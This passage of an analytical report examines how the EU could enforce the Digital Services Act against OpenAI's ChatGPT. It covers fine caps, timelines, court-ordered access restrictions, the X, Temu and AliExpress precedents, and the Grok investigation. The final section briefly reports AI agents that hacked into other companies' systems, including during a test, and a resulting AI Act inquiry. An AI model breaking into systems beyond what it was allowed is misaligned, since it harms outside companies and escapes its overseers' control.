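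The Commission can reopen a settled case if the company breaks its commitments, if it supplied wrong information, or if the facts change materially. The facts about a chatbot change quickly. For example, if OpenAI promised a safety check designed for one model and then replaced the model, the Commission could reopen the case on the ground that the check no longer worked.

### The decision and the supervision that follows

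If the Commission finds a breach, it must order the company to comply within a reasonable period and may also fine it. Otherwise, it must formally close the investigation.

Breaches of Articles 33 to 43, which contain most of OpenAI's new duties, also lead to closer supervision. OpenAI must submit an action plan and commit to an independent audit of how it carries out the plan. The Board has one month to give an opinion on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient.

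The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continued for some time, from when it ended. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. For example, if OpenAI neglected a duty until the end of 2027 and the Commission took no investigative steps, the Commission could fine it until the end of 2032. If the Commission did take such steps, it could have until as late as the end of 2037, plus any time in court.

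OpenAI could challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### The maximum penalties for OpenAI

Article 74, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, sets two caps on fines. The 6% cap applies to a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the DSA, disobeys interim measures or breaks a binding commitment. The 1% cap applies to failures to cooperate, such as giving false information or refusing an inspection. Under Article 76, the Commission can also charge periodic penalty payments for each day a company fails to obey certain decisions.

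OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports. The table shows the maximum penalties at that revenue and at a hypothetical annual revenue of $30 billion.

| Penalty | Cap | With revenue of $13 billion | With revenue of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for a breach | 6% of annual turnover | $780 million | $1.8 billion |
| Fine for false or missing information | 1% of annual turnover | $130 million | $300 million |
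| Periodic payment | 5% of average daily turnover, per day | $1.8 million a day | $4.1 million a day |

At an exchange rate of $1.14 to the euro, $780 million is about €680 million.

The maximum fine depends on OpenAI's revenue in the financial year before the Commission's decision, regardless of when the breach happened. OpenAI's extra duties start at the end of 2026, so the maximum for breaching them would depend on its 2026 revenue at the earliest. If its revenue keeps growing, the maximum will be higher than $780 million.

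Article 76 limits periodic payments to 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. The only sensible reading of this badly worded limit is 5% of average daily turnover. Read literally, it could let the Commission charge 5% of a year's turnover every day, which would add up to a full year's turnover in 20 days.

### Whose turnover counts

A court case brought by X Corp could affect how the Commission calculates the cap on fines for OpenAI. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) quotes the Commission's decision as referring to the turnover of either X Holdings or the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Elon Musk". But Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the Commission had not based the fine on the revenues of Musk's businesses as a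 whole.

Both accounts may be right. The €120 million fine is 6% of €2 billion, so if X Holdings alone had at least that much turnover, the Commission did not need to choose between the two figures.

The Commission's register lists OpenAI's Irish company as the provider, but the Commission would almost certainly want to count the whole group's revenue. EU competition law has long treated a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as one business. The US government objects that the Commission's approach to X ignores the legal separation between a company and its shareholders, and includes Musk businesses that have no connection with X.

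If the court agreed, OpenAI might argue for a lower cap based only on its Irish company's turnover. Its argument would be weaker than Musk's, because OpenAI's US parent develops the models behind the service.

### How the Commission sets the amount

The caps are a poor guide to the likely fine. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach, but the DSA has no formula for calculating a fine from these factors. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the factors in that fine as the nature of the breach, its gravity in terms of the EU users affected, and its duration. The Commission regarded a failure to assess risks properly as particularly serious.

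AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and argued that it did not reflect improvements and commitments the company had already made, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). OpenAI could argue something similar, and could add that no company has yet applied these duties to a standalone chatbot. But by the time of any fine, the DSA's risk rules will have been in force for several years, and OpenAI will have been able to learn from the Commission's decisions on other companies.

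The fines on Temu and AliExpress were far below the maximum if the turnover of their whole groups counts. Temu's owner, PDD, reports annual revenue of more than $50 billion, and AliExpress's owner, Alibaba, more than $130 billion, so each fine was less than half a percent of the group's revenue. For OpenAI, half a percent of its $13 billion revenue would be $65 million. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the Commission could be stricter about a breach that endangered people's lives.

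### When a court can restrict access to ChatGPT

The Commission cannot block ChatGPT in the EU itself. It can only start a procedure that ends in an Irish court:

1. The Commission must have used all its other powers without ending the breach. The breach must also be causing serious harm that nobody can prevent under other EU or national law.
2. The Commission invites comments for at least 14 working days, then asks Coimisiún na Meán to act.
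3. The Irish regulator requires OpenAI's management body to adopt an action plan and carry it out.
4. If the harm continues and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the regulator can ask a court to restrict access temporarily.

A restriction lasts four weeks, and the court can allow the regulator to extend it. Before each extension, the regulator must consider how many people would lose access to lawful information and whether they have good alternatives.

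OpenAI's refusal to provide an advertisement repository could never meet these conditions, however long it lasted, but a persistent failure to stop ChatGPT from producing child abuse images might. Even if it did, the court would have to decide whether cutting off all of ChatGPT's users was proportionate.

### The fines so far

| | X | Temu | AliExpress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proceedings | December 2023 | 31 October 2024 | March 2024 |
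| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | July 2025 | June 2025 |
| Fine | 5 December 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Amount | €120 million | €200 million | €550 million |
| Grounds | Misleading blue ticks, obstruction of researchers, defective advertisement repository | Inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products | Inadequate assessment of that risk and inadequate measures against it |

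The fine on AliExpress is the largest under the DSA (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). No later fine is known as of 6 December 2026.

X let anyone pay for a blue tick, which the Commission found misleading. That part of the case rested on the ban on manipulative design, which applies only to platforms. The other parts concerned duties on research data and advertising, which also bind OpenAI. The decision shows that the Commission will fine a company for poor transparency even without proof that its content harmed anyone. The Commission has since approved X's plan for correcting the breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

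**Temu**'s case is the most useful precedent for OpenAI's first risk assessment, because the Commission fined the company for a poor assessment alone. Temu relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often its customers would encounter illegal products. It also failed to examine properly how its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread those products. OpenAI would make similar mistakes if it cited general research on chatbots without testing ChatGPT, or ignored how ChatGPT's memory and choice of sources can make a wrong answer more harmful.

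As well as using Temu's documents, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had small parts that could come off and suffocate a child.

The Commission could test ChatGPT in a similar way by having people ask it medical or election questions from ordinary accounts. The results would be harder to use, because the law sets safety limits for chargers but no acceptable error rate for a chatbot. The Commission could still compare the results with OpenAI's own estimates and ask OpenAI to explain any differences.

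AliExpress had not properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and it had overestimated how well its detection system worked (Vimal, 2026, *EU fines Chinese company AliExpress €550m over sale of illegal goods*). The Commission also found the company's measures against illegal products ineffective. OpenAI could face the same criticism if it told the Commission that its filters worked well but could not show how many dangerous answers they missed. AliExpress said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

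### How long a case against OpenAI might take

The Commission fined Temu almost exactly two years after designating it. The last column of the table applies the same intervals to ChatGPT, for illustration only.

| Step | Temu | Time after designation | Same interval for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | 31 May 2024 | | 31 August 2026 |
| First request for information | 28 June 2024 | 4 weeks | Late September 2026 |
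| Formal proceedings | 31 October 2024 | 5 months | End of January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | July 2025 | 14 months | October 2027 |
| Fine | 28 May 2026 | 24 months | August 2028 |
| Approval of the action plan | 26 October 2026 | 29 months | January 2029 |

The process is already slower for OpenAI than it was for Temu, since the Commission's register showed no request to OpenAI by early November. A case about ChatGPT could also take longer because the Commission and OpenAI may have to argue about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, whereas nobody disputed that Temu's shop was the designated service.

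The Temu case continued after the fine. In October 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan with five measures, including a risk analysis specific to Temu and "reliable metrics" to show whether its safeguards work. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment. Regulators will therefore receive the corrected analysis in about February 2027, more than two and a half years after Temu's designation, a period in which OpenAI could release several generations of models.

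### The investigation of Grok

Of the Commission's open cases, the one about Grok, the chatbot in X, involves the service most like ChatGPT. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Commission opened its investigation in January 2026 and had not announced a decision when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December.

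Vergnolle studied X's three yearly risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of the social network or a "related system", and wants the Commission to define that term clearly.

A clear definition of a related system could help settle whether OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search function. But the Commission could instead find that Grok was part of X, because X's users could use it on the network and spread its images there. The Commission would then not need to define a related system, and its decision would be less useful for answering the question about ChatGPT.

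Vergnolle asks how the Commission could act on disputed harms, such as disinformation, if it cannot enforce the law over child abuse images, which are plainly illegal. The comparison is reasonable, but even when images are illegal, the Commission still has to show what X should have assessed and which safeguards it should have had. It would have to show the same for OpenAI in a case about ChatGPT. If the Grok case takes as long as the three that ended in fines, a decision would come between August 2027 and May 2028.

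### Pressure from the US government

In February 2026 Musk, X and xAI Holdings each challenged the €120 million fine in the General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. US officials have criticised the DSA as censorship, and on 24 September the Trump administration asked to join the proceedings on the challengers' side. The Justice Department accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against American companies.

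The Commission replied that it had a solid case and that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right". Its spokesman also said the dispute would not affect wider relations with Washington, including talks on tariffs (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). We would expect a regulator to say this in public, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission will treat the next American company.

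Bloomberg described X's fine as lower than expected, and the two larger fines went to Chinese-owned shops. The Commission may be more cautious with American companies, but the gap could also reflect the different breaches, since it is easier to prove that a charger is dangerous than that a social network misleads people.

The Commission has also continued to pursue American companies. On 3 December 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports that millions of these advertisements had received billions of views in the EU. The findings concern Meta's risk assessment and safety measures, so the Commission could use the same reasoning against OpenAI if fraudulent advertisements became common in ChatGPT.

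### Court challenges and staff

X's case is the first challenge to a DSA fine to reach the General Court. The ruling could affect how the Commission identifies the provider of a service, calculates fines and enforces researchers' access to data. *CITR Members Intervene in DSA Court Case to uphold Data Access* describes how members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research asked to support the Commission because X's conduct had kept researchers from using public data.

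The General Court took about two years to decide Amazon's and Zalando's challenges to their designations. At that pace, it would rule on X's fine in 2028, around the time a case against OpenAI might end if it followed Temu's timetable. The Commission might delay fining OpenAI to take account of the ruling, although the law does not require it to.

The Commission's staff also have more services to supervise. There are now 28, and each must submit a risk assessment and undergo an audit every year. A case about ChatGPT would need people who can design tests for a language model, and AI companies can usually pay them more than the Commission can. The Commission can appoint outside experts or borrow specialists from national regulators. It can also choose simpler cases, since a missing advertisement repository would be much easier to prove than a failure to reduce emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

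### The separate inquiry under the AI Act

The Commission may soon investigate OpenAI under the AI Act, for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's designation under the DSA. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked other companies. Formal investigations could begin as early as December. The AI Act's maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, which is half the DSA's maximum and would be about $390 million on revenue of $13 billion.

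The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, was already making inquiries in October. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The answer will not affect OpenAI's duties under the DSA, which depend on ChatGPT's designation as a search engine.

The Commission cannot freely move evidence from a DSA case to an AI Act case. Under Article 79, it may use information from DSA requests, interviews and inspections only for the purposes of the DSA. If the Commission obtained a document through a DSA request that was also relevant to the hacking incidents, the AI Office would have to obtain it separately under the AI Act.

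OpenAI could be fined under both laws. Under recital 144 of the DSA, the Commission should take account of earlier fines for the same facts, so that the total stays proportionate. But a fine over an agent that broke into another company's systems during a test would rest on largely different facts from a fine over, for example, a poor assessment of ChatGPT's medical answers, so one would probably not reduce the other.
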